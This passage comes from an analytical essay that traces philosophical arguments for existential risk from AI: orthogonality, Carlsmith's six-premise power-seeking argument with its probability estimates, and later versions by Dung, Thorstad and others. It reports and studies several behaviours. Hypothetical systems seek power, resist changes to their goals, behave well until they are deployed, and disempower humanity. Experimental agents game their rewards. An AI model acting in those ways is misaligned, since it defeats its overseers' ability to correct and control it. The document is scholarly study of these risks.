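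The argument lacks a reason to expect developers to build a dangerous system despite the danger, but the next part of the chapter contains one. In a close race, a team that pauses to install safety controls may lose its lead, so it may decide not to pause. Vold and Harris present this as a separate source of risk, but it would also help turn the control problem argument into one about what is likely.

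### "Logically independent"

Two statements are logically independent if neither the truth nor the falsity of one settles whether the other is true. In this sense P3 is close to Bostrom's thesis, and the word "logically" serves the same purpose as his "in principle". P3 is slightly stronger, because it drops his "more or less", which allowed for exceptions. The argument needs only the weaker claim that there are some dangerous goals a highly capable system could have.

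Bostrom is partly responsible for the stronger wording. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a passage from his book that calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables", though he adds "with some caveats". Two variables are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Independence in that sense would mean that even very high intelligence does not make good goals any more likely, a claim that neither Bostrom's thesis nor P3 implies.

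Some readers take the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a poll in which 14 of 16 people chose that reading. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. These samples are tiny, and the change between them suggests that many people had no settled interpretation. Critics also attack the stronger reading, that intelligence and goals are unrelated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario for assuming an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may be true of organisms, but it doesn't show that a machine with a different history couldn't plan well for a pointless goal.

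Vold and Harris also changed the defence of the thesis. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, among others, had objected that a superintelligence would surpass people at moral thinking and would therefore be benevolent. Vold and Harris answer with Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, so even a very intelligent system might never learn moral facts, such as that killing people is wrong. Bostrom had appealed to a different claim of Hume's, that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, so the machine may know that killing is wrong and not care. Bostrom's answer is better, because a system that excels in virtually every field would presumably understand ethics too.

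### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turned Metzinger's kind of objection into a charge against the logic of the argument. The article appeared online in 2021 and in the March 2022 issue of the journal *Ratio*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) names it as an exception to a general shortage of rigorous scholarly work on the sceptical side. Its version of the argument is the shortest:

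1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it. (the singularity claim)
2. "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals." (the orthogonality thesis)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Neither premise includes a claim about harm, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow even if every word keeps the same meaning throughout. The argument also needs the premise that a system that nobody controls and that could have any goal is an existential risk. Most readers would accept this premise if "risk" means any chance above zero.

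Müller and Cannon object instead that the argument's two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the singularity claim, they say, it means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, as in Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They think each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

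They try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes implausible. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a being with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would be dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win once someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to think like the general. They then ask why a machine that could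 think this broadly wouldn't also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but they also seem to suppose it could never conclude that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They still accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and they allow that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument.

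### Replies from defenders of orthogonality

The mathematician Olle Häggström had commented on drafts of the article and answered it within months. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he doubts that it would change that goal, for the same reason as Bostrom. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge the switch by the number of paperclips, and would usually decide against it.

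He allows exceptions, as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of them if it does. The maximizer would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, uses cases that depend on the machine's surroundings to refute the strong thesis that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. These cases don't refute the weaker thesis that each pairing is possible in some environment, which is closer to Bostrom's "in principle".

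In discussing the Go program, Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing so. It can likewise consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but the answer is no if "utility" means games of Go won.

That reply works only if no standard of value holds for everyone, whatever their goals. Häggström recognizes this and gives the view that would defeat it a name, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". On this view, objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. If all three claims are true, he concedes, the paperclip maximizer would probably give up its goal. Humanity might still not survive, because if pleasure is the only thing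 of value, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with matter that feels more pleasure.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but not certain that it is false. He infers from this that the risk is above zero and that the conclusion therefore stands. This defence makes the conclusion very weak, since a chance of one in a trillion is also above zero. Häggström adds that he means nothing so small and puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent, but he gives his reasons for that figure in another book.

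In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in the journal *Analysis* in 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung gave the simpler reply that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might reason about ethics better than any philosopher and be able to revise its goal, yet have no motive to act on its moral conclusions or make that revision.

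Dung also thinks that Häggström's Tall Order is less of a threat than it looks. Its last part resembles moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65 per cent leaned towards moral realism, so neither view is unusual. But internalism, on Dung's account, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalists will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung observes, makes the machine no less dangerous. A defender of the Tall Order would have to show that great intelligence brings sincere moral judgement, not just correct answers.

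The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is still that people seem to change even their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as hunger, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers act against that drive for something they value more. His other suggestion, that AI systems may differ from people, has more support. Developers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function, the formula used to measure its performance. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung admits that it is an open question whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

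The replies largely answer the charge of equivocation. In both premises, "intelligence" can mean broad skill at achieving goals, which can include understanding ethics without caring about it. The replies don't show how often reflection would change a real machine's goals, but that is a question about likelihood, not the argument's validity.

### Where each objection lands

The same doubt about AI risk can contradict a premise in one version and nothing at all in another.

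| Objection | Danaher | Vold and Harris | Müller and Cannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI will get far ahead of its rivals | Premise 1, if a big lead is impossible | P1, if a big lead is impossible | No premise about rivals |
| We could control a superintelligence | Premise 1 | P2 | Premise 1 |
| A superintelligence would reject a pointless goal | Premise 2 | P3 | Premise 2 |
| Most goals give a machine no reason to take over | Premise 3 | P4 | No premise about this |
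| Developers will probably avoid dangerous goals | Only the word "easily" in the conclusion | No premise about this | No premise about this |

Müller and Cannon focus on whether intelligence brings moral insight rather than on why a machine with an odd goal would hurt anyone. They mention instrumental convergence only while asking whether instrumental intelligence could be dangerous. Someone who knew only their version could accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and still have no reason to expect a machine that counts grains of sand to do harm.

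Later critics have focused on this missing step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no leading defence of the convergence thesis makes it strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from the pursuit of power and treats orthogonality as a further premise needed to reach catastrophe. It is easy to see where such objections and replies fit in the versions by Danaher and by Vold and Harris, but not in the *Ratio* version.

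None of the three lists covers the last row of the table. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely because they expect developers to be careful can accept every premise on all three. Carlsmith's argument, also from 2021, includes premises about what developers will probably do, with a probability for each.

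## 2021 to 2025: Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith included developers' decisions among the premises of his argument. He was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it is that people will lose control of AI systems by 2070, with permanent and catastrophic results. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right.

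Carlsmith starts with an informal worry, that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". People often support it by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of how they build AI. The six premises are his attempt at a more exact argument. He calls it a version of the "core argument" about misaligned AI and says there are others.

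### APS systems

The premises concern systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates to APS:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

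AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go, so it has no strategic awareness. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a language model a planner in this sense, because it would have to choose its outputs to achieve some objective. A strategically aware system could predict what would happen if people tried to turn it off about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction when it planned.

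Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold for APS systems lower than superintelligence. He admits that some of them might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. The lower threshold makes it easier to believe that APS systems will exist, but harder to believe that they will defeat everybody.

### The premises

Slightly shortened, the argument predicts that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
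2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, will be much harder than building ones that do but are "superficially attractive to deploy anyway".
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together will do more than $1 trillion of damage.
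5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

After each premise except the first, Carlsmith adds a vertical bar, meaning "given that", and the numbers of the premises before it. Premise 5 therefore concerns how likely disempowerment is in a world where APS systems exist, safe ones are much harder to build, and unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage, rather than how likely AI is to disempower humanity overall.

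Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned if its designers didn't intend it and the system's objectives caused it. A trading program that loses money because it wrongly predicted a share price isn't misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a bad presentation. Such behaviour need not threaten humanity. If the objectives of a system that runs an electricity grid are slightly wrong, it might supply only one of two towns in some storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to gain influence or to stop anyone from repairing it.

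Premise 3 is about practical alignment, which Carlsmith distinguished from full alignment. As far as power-seeking goes, a system is practically aligned if none of the inputs it actually receives leads it to seek power in misaligned ways, and fully aligned if no physically possible input would. Similarly, a cashier who would steal only from an unlocked bank vault is honest in practice when working in a shop without one. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult but found the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge.

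Carlsmith states a version of instrumental convergence as a key hypothesis, but it is not one of his six premises. He says that if an APS system ever plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective, people should expect by default that it isn't fully aligned with respect to power-seeking either. He mentions an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek. The AIs learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. The hypothesis implies only that some possible input would cause power-seeking, so someone can accept it and still reject premises 3 and 4, which concern inputs that systems will actually encounter.

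Premises 4, 5 and 6 are enough to yield the conclusion. If deployed systems take over and the result is an existential catastrophe, it makes no difference whether the incentives to build them were strong. The first three premises make the fourth believable. Carlsmith notes that even if premise 2 is false, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity.

### From six guesses to 5 per cent

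Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, meaning his own degree of confidence, on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan strategically may do the work |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
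| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | People may still contain systems that have done this much damage |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | A future that AI systems control might be a good one |

The probability that all six are true is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises.

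The total depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the premises. Raising premise 3 from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the total to about 10 per cent, and doing the same to premise 5 doubles it again, to about 21 per cent. Lowering premise 3 to 10 per cent reduces the original total to 1.3 per cent. A reader who thinks recent progress has settled premise 1 can set it at 100 per cent, which raises the original total to about 8 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He reported that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and he asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

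In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He didn't say which premises had changed. Complete certainty about both premise 1 and premise 2 would bring the total only to 9.9 per cent, so faster AI progress alone would not explain the change. Unless he was now giving more weight to scenarios outside the six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about alignment or about how people would cope with its failure.

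### No explosion and no single winner

Chalmers's argument depends on each generation of machines designing a better one, and Bostrom's on one project pulling far ahead, but Carlsmith assumes neither. He distinguishes five things that people often conflate: a fast rise in capabilities, a rise that breaks with past trends, a rise that leaves one group far ahead, feedback in which AI speeds up AI research, and a single system improving itself. Each could make matters worse, but he thinks serious risk can arise without any of them. He points out that no one person or country rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans. In the same way, thousands of rival AI systems of similar strength could leave humans powerless.

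Doubts about the intelligence explosion therefore don't contradict any of the six premises. They do affect the probabilities, because Carlsmith is less certain that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into disempowerment if capabilities rise slowly. A slow rise gives people more chances to notice and correct failures.

Carlsmith relies mostly on how people behave, rather than on a sudden leap in capability. He imagines highly intelligent chimpanzees that could quickly design a vaccine during a pandemic, or win an election for whoever employed them. Some people would use them despite the risk, and more cautious people would fall behind. He expects the same with APS systems, especially if they behave well until somebody deploys them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Early failures would serve as warnings, but he doubts the warnings will be enough. He compares the problem to climate change,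 which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the danger in the 1980s. One anonymous reviewer called this comparison misleading, since far more people can emit carbon dioxide than will be able to build an APS system. That is a fair point, and it suggests that governments may find AI easier to police than emissions.

The orthogonality thesis isn't a premise either. In a footnote, Carlsmith credits Chalmers with observing that intelligent systems could tend strongly towards the same goals in practice even if Bostrom is right about what is possible in principle. Under premise 6, Carlsmith discusses the hope that they will tend towards morally good goals, as a reason to think that a world under AI control might turn out well. He doubts that they will, arguing that a system programmed to lose at chess will not begin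 trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. Müller and Cannon's objection would therefore apply to a different premise here than in their own version of the argument. It might also count against premise 3, because a machine that discovered morality and acted on it would presumably be easier to make safe.

### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and assign their own probabilities to its premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) first appeared in December 2021 and grew to include twelve public reviews. Seven reviewers gave an overall probability below Carlsmith's 5 per cent and five gave a higher one. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent, from David Thorstad, to above 77 per cent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a median just under 3 per cent. Because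 Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, the median is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* now also includes their results. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where others joined them. They made their final revisions in May 2023. The last column of the table gives the medians of their final answers.

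| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 77% | 10% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 75% | 30% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4 | 65% | 90% | 95% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 95% | 75% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 98% | none given | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 65% | 2% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The totals don't show which premises people disagree about. The philosopher David Wallace put the overall risk at only 2 per cent, almost entirely because he thought it only 10 per cent likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 (premise 1). If they were, his other answers would imply a risk of about 17 per cent, more than three times Carlsmith's total. AI has advanced quickly since then, so his review now seems more worrying than reassuring.

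Thorstad was sceptical for different reasons. He thought APS systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but found the argument for instrumental convergence too thin and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. Replacing his figures for premises 3 and 5 with Carlsmith's raises his total about 32,000-fold, to 0.7 per cent. Evidence about the pace of AI progress would not settle that disagreement. Thorstad later restated the argument with his own labels in order to criticise it.

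The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that APS systems would be feasible, that people would want them and that safe ones would be much harder to build (premises 1 to 3). But they expected people to keep failures small, and gave disempowerment only a 5 per cent chance even if failures caused a trillion dollars of damage. Replacing only their medians for premises 4 and 5 with Carlsmith's figures brings the product of all six premises to 4.3 per cent, close to his own total.

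They also gave premise 6 only 40 per cent. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a good record of predicting elections carries little weight. Some reviewers had similar doubts. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50 per cent because he thought the values of the systems in control would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than ours.

Some of the superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40 per cent, half their figure for APS systems. The definitions differ, so the two answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify the gap. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control general AI by 2200, assuming that such AI arrives by 2070, so the 1 per cent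 figure alone understates the risk they saw.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and nobody has yet checked forecasters' records on questions about the 2070s. He did become somewhat less confident in his own view, reasoning that if higher estimates from them would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so.

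### Do long arguments make disasters look unlikely?

Some reviewers thought the method suffered from what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Splitting an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look improbable, because people hesitate to give any step more than, say, 90 per cent. Six steps at 90 per cent multiply to 53 per cent, and twelve multiply to 28 per cent, even if the twelve describe the same events as the six.

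People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Anyone estimating premise 5 has to suppose that people have already ignored warnings and lost a trillion dollars to machines they couldn't control. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a figure.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent and called that figure much too low. He replaced the six premises with three claims and gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He also thought Carlsmith had the structure backwards, because it is survival that requires many things to go right. If survival depends on four successes, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, humanity has only a 41 per cent chance of surviving. A long list of requirements for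 an outcome therefore makes it seem less likely than it is, whether that outcome is safety or disaster.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. In an appendix he compressed the argument into three premises with credences of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again give about 5 per cent. He also wrote versions in which each premise is a claim that things will go well. These versions don't test the bias very well, because he deliberately made his answers consistent and, as he admitted, was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. His better reply is that a short argument can hide necessary steps. Someone who guesses the final number directly still has to take account of incentives, alignment and human responses, but nobody can see how they did so. He also acknowledged that catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover, which makes their product a lower bound.

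The reviews contain some evidence for the objection. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 per cent, yet he put the overall risk at 65 per cent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall estimate. These gaps show that people may not believe the product of their own answers, but neither proves that the method is biased. Kokotajlo may have been counting other routes to disaster, and the superforecasters' medians need not multiply to their median total, because the median for each premise can come from a different person.

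Rohin Shah, who wrote up Carlsmith's report for the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. Their product was 3 per cent, later revised to about 4. This is good evidence that Carlsmith's credences aren't eccentric, but only weak evidence that the list of premises is unbiased, because Shah used the same list and any bias in it would have affected both estimates.

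### From a shared document to an Oxford book

Carlsmith published the report as an online draft in April 2021 and invited comments. In June 2022 he posted it on arXiv, a website where authors post their own research papers, with an abstract and the note about the higher estimate. The six premises in its introduction were the same as in the draft.

However, the arXiv text contains two other versions of the premises. In the last section, where Carlsmith assigns his credences, premise 2 mentions only building APS systems, not deploying them, and premise 3 uses the term "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking). The abstract is much shorter and omits the trillion-dollar figure. There, Carlsmith writes only that some systems will seek power "in high-impact ways", which is vaguer and easier to satisfy. Later writers could therefore quote the premises accurately but present slightly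 different claims, depending on which version they used.

Other writers soon made bigger changes. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with the review's own claims, which it describes as closely related but not identical. The year 2070 becomes "the not-too-distant future". Premise 3, which compares the difficulty of building safe and dangerous systems, becomes the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. The new claim is easier to investigate, since a single clear case would establish it. But it could be true even if safe systems were as easy to build as dangerous ones, in which case developers would have much less reason to deploy the dangerous ones.

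Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced an edited text less than half as long as the original. The new title, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, is no longer a question. The shorter version concludes that the risk is greater than 10 per cent, a figure that the longer report gives only in notes beside its original estimate of 5 per cent. Writers who cite "Carlsmith's estimate" can therefore correctly give either figure.

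The shorter text appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), an open-access collection from Oxford University Press about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Thorstad, who co-edited the book, had given the argument the lowest probability of any reviewer. The volume is peer-reviewed, so encyclopedia writers no longer have to treat the argument as an unpublished report, but the Stanford encyclopedia's rewritten entry on AI ethics still leaves it out.

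## 2023 to 2026: journal surveys and critics choose their targets

By 2024, philosophers who wrote about AI risk in journals mostly discussed two arguments, one about AI systems that seek power and one about runaway improvement in AI. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini called these "two influential arguments" in their 2024 survey for *Philosophy Compass*. They set aside misuse and human error, and said they lacked the space to cover every form of risk in detail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad wrote that there is wide agreement about which two arguments matter most, including the one about power-seeking, and cited only this survey as evidence. A single survey can't show wide agreement, especially when its authors chose their topics partly to save space.

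The survey has no numbered premises for the first argument, which Bales and his co-authors call the Problem of Power-Seeking. They ask four questions and sketch an answer to each:

- Why would AI systems seek power? Resources, survival and self-improvement help with many different goals.
- Why would they get it? They may be far more capable than people, huge numbers of cheap copies may work together, or people may hand power over, as when an army lets AI control its drones.
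- Why would that be a catastrophe? Systems with enough power may disempower people to stop them from interfering, or take resources that people need.
- Why would anyone build them? Some developers won't take the danger seriously, competition rewards haste, and a system may seem safe until somebody deploys it.

These questions cover much the same ground as Carlsmith's premises, but because they aren't claims, sceptics can't deny them and readers can't assign them probabilities. Bales and colleagues do mention Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent as an example of the view that catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously.

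They credit the argument to Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith. Kirk-Giannini called power-seeking the most influential argument for catastrophic risk, and said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, "among others", had developed it, in the programme for the 2024 *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*. The workshop was held by the MINT Lab, a philosophy group at the Australian National University. Carlsmith, who had set out the argument in numbered premises, is presumably one of the others. In the talk, Kirk-Giannini asked what remained of the "traditional" argument after recent criticism, and concluded that there was still cause for serious concern.

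The survey relies on Chalmers's paper and Bostrom's 2014 book for the argument about rapid progress after human-level AI. It reproduces Chalmers's premises with the qualifications about time and defeaters that the Stanford encyclopedia had dropped in 2018. But it defines AI+ as AI that "surpasses most humans", whereas Chalmers defines it as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The survey's weaker definition makes the second premise easier to accept and the third harder. A machine that surpasses most people may still be worse at AI research than the specialists who built it, so there is less reason to expect it to design a better successor.

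The survey also cites evolution and recent progress in deep learning in support of the first premise. It doesn't mention brain emulation, which was Chalmers's main argument for that premise in 2012. This omission barely weakens the argument, because AI has advanced through machine learning rather than by copying brains.

In Bostrom's version, AI improves quickly when the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power, is large compared with the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. Once AI systems do most of the work themselves, any gain in their ability adds proportionately to the effort. Bales and colleagues recognise Chalmers's proportionality thesis here, and doubt that it always makes sense. If design ability C rises in proportion to intelligence I, then C = aI for some fixed number a. But this equation makes no sense if intelligence can only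 be ranked, as judges might rank three novels without being able to say that the best is twice as good as the worst.

They add, in the thesis's favour, that the connection may be slow and indirect. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might improve design only after years of trial and error, or by giving human engineers ideas for a different system. Allowing for this makes the thesis more believable, but a slower connection also makes the result less like an explosion.

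Bales and colleagues connect the singularity argument to power-seeking in two ways. An intelligence explosion might produce the highly capable systems that then seek power, or a power-seeking system might start an explosion by improving itself. They consider both arguments unsettled. In 2025, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini followed this survey with one in the same journal on ways to make AI safe.

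### Dung's five premises

Leonard Dung, who defended the orthogonality thesis in *Analysis*, complained in another article of 2024 that the argument for existential risk had no canonical and detailed exposition. Much of the discussion was in blog posts and think-tank reports, which academics have little incentive to answer carefully, so he thought that the criticism was often poor. He offered his own version as a clearer target. In shortened form, it predicts that by 2100:

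1. Humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI, somebody will build it.
3. If somebody builds it, somebody will build a misaligned system of that kind.
4. If somebody builds a misaligned one, some such system will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such a system tries, it will succeed.
6. So AI will permanently disempower humanity.

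Unlike Vold and Harris's argument, Dung's is valid as it stands, and its conclusion is that disempowerment will happen, not just that it could. Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. If a reader gives each of the first four premises a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, and treats premise 5 as certain, the conclusion has a probability of about 41 per cent.

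Premise 5 is nearly certain because Dung calls a system capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This definition moves much of the difficulty into premise 1. People who expect humans to contain rogue AI systems can reject Carlsmith's fifth premise, but they can resist Dung's argument only by denying that anyone will be able to build a system that strong. That denial is a prediction about both computer science and human defences.

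| Claim | Carlsmith | Bales and colleagues | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems | Premise 1 | Background assumption | Part of premise 1 |
| People will build or deploy dangerous ones | Premises 2 and 3 | Fourth question | Premises 2 and 3 |
| The systems will seek power | Premise 4 | First question | Premise 4 |
| They will get it | Premise 5 | Second question | Premise 5, by definition of "capable" in premise 1 |
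| The result is a catastrophe | Premise 6 | Third question | Discussed after the argument |

Dung was partly responding to Thorstad, who had complained on his blog in 2023 that Carlsmith left steps of his reasoning implicit. But Thorstad kept using Carlsmith's list.

### Carlsmith's premises with labels

In his 2024 working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad introduced Carlsmith's argument as "a leading formulation", and he used the phrase again in a 2026 paper. The 2026 paper takes its wording of the argument from Carlsmith's shorter text, which omits the trillion-dollar threshold, and names the premises Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* had already given names to its own versions of the premises in 2023.

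Thorstad mentions a less visible change in a note. Carlsmith had stated each premise after the first on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and Thorstad treats them all as unconditional claims. This affects any probability calculated from the premises. Carlsmith gave disempowerment 40 per cent, but only for a world in which misaligned systems have already done enormous damage. Without that assumption, his figures give it about 5.4 per cent, because the damage has to occur before it can grow into disempowerment.

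Multiplying by 5.4 per cent instead of the correct 40 per cent would lower the total from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, because it would count the doubts about the earlier premises twice.

The safe way to find a minimum probability for a conclusion drawn from unconditional premises is to add up the doubts about each premise and subtract the total from 100 per cent. Here, a 35 per cent doubt about Possibility and a 95 per cent doubt about Disempowerment already total more than 100 per cent, so the argument guarantees no minimum. The reader can conclude only that the premises are no more likely to all be true than the least likely one is to be true. Thorstad calculates no probability in the paper, so using unconditional premises doesn't damage his case. But his list can't simply replace Carlsmith's in an estimate of the risk, even though the two look almost identical.

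### From useful to catastrophic

Instrumental convergence isn't one of Carlsmith's six premises, but Thorstad argues that the leading defences of Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking depend on it. He starts from Bostrom's 2012 sentence, which infers what agents will pursue from what would help them. Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a stronger one:

- Goal Realization: some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
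- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with existentially catastrophic results.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The first claim can therefore be true without the second. He does pursue money to some extent, since he hopes to receive his salary every month, but this doesn't mean that he wants to rule the world, which most people find unappealing. Thorstad points out that Dung and the *Philosophy Compass* survey define convergence only as usefulness, the weakest of the three claims.

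He concludes that the argument requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He is right that ordinary Goal Pursuit isn't enough, since a machine that wants a little more electricity threatens nobody. But Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger than Carlsmith's premises. It concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power. His fifth premise concerns the combined effect of their power-seeking, and thousands of systems could together disempower people even if none of them wanted to control everything.

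Thorstad argues that the deployment of misaligned systems would not be enough to support the strong claim, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

Experiments have produced many milder failures. One system was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys but began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad objects that many of these cases involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

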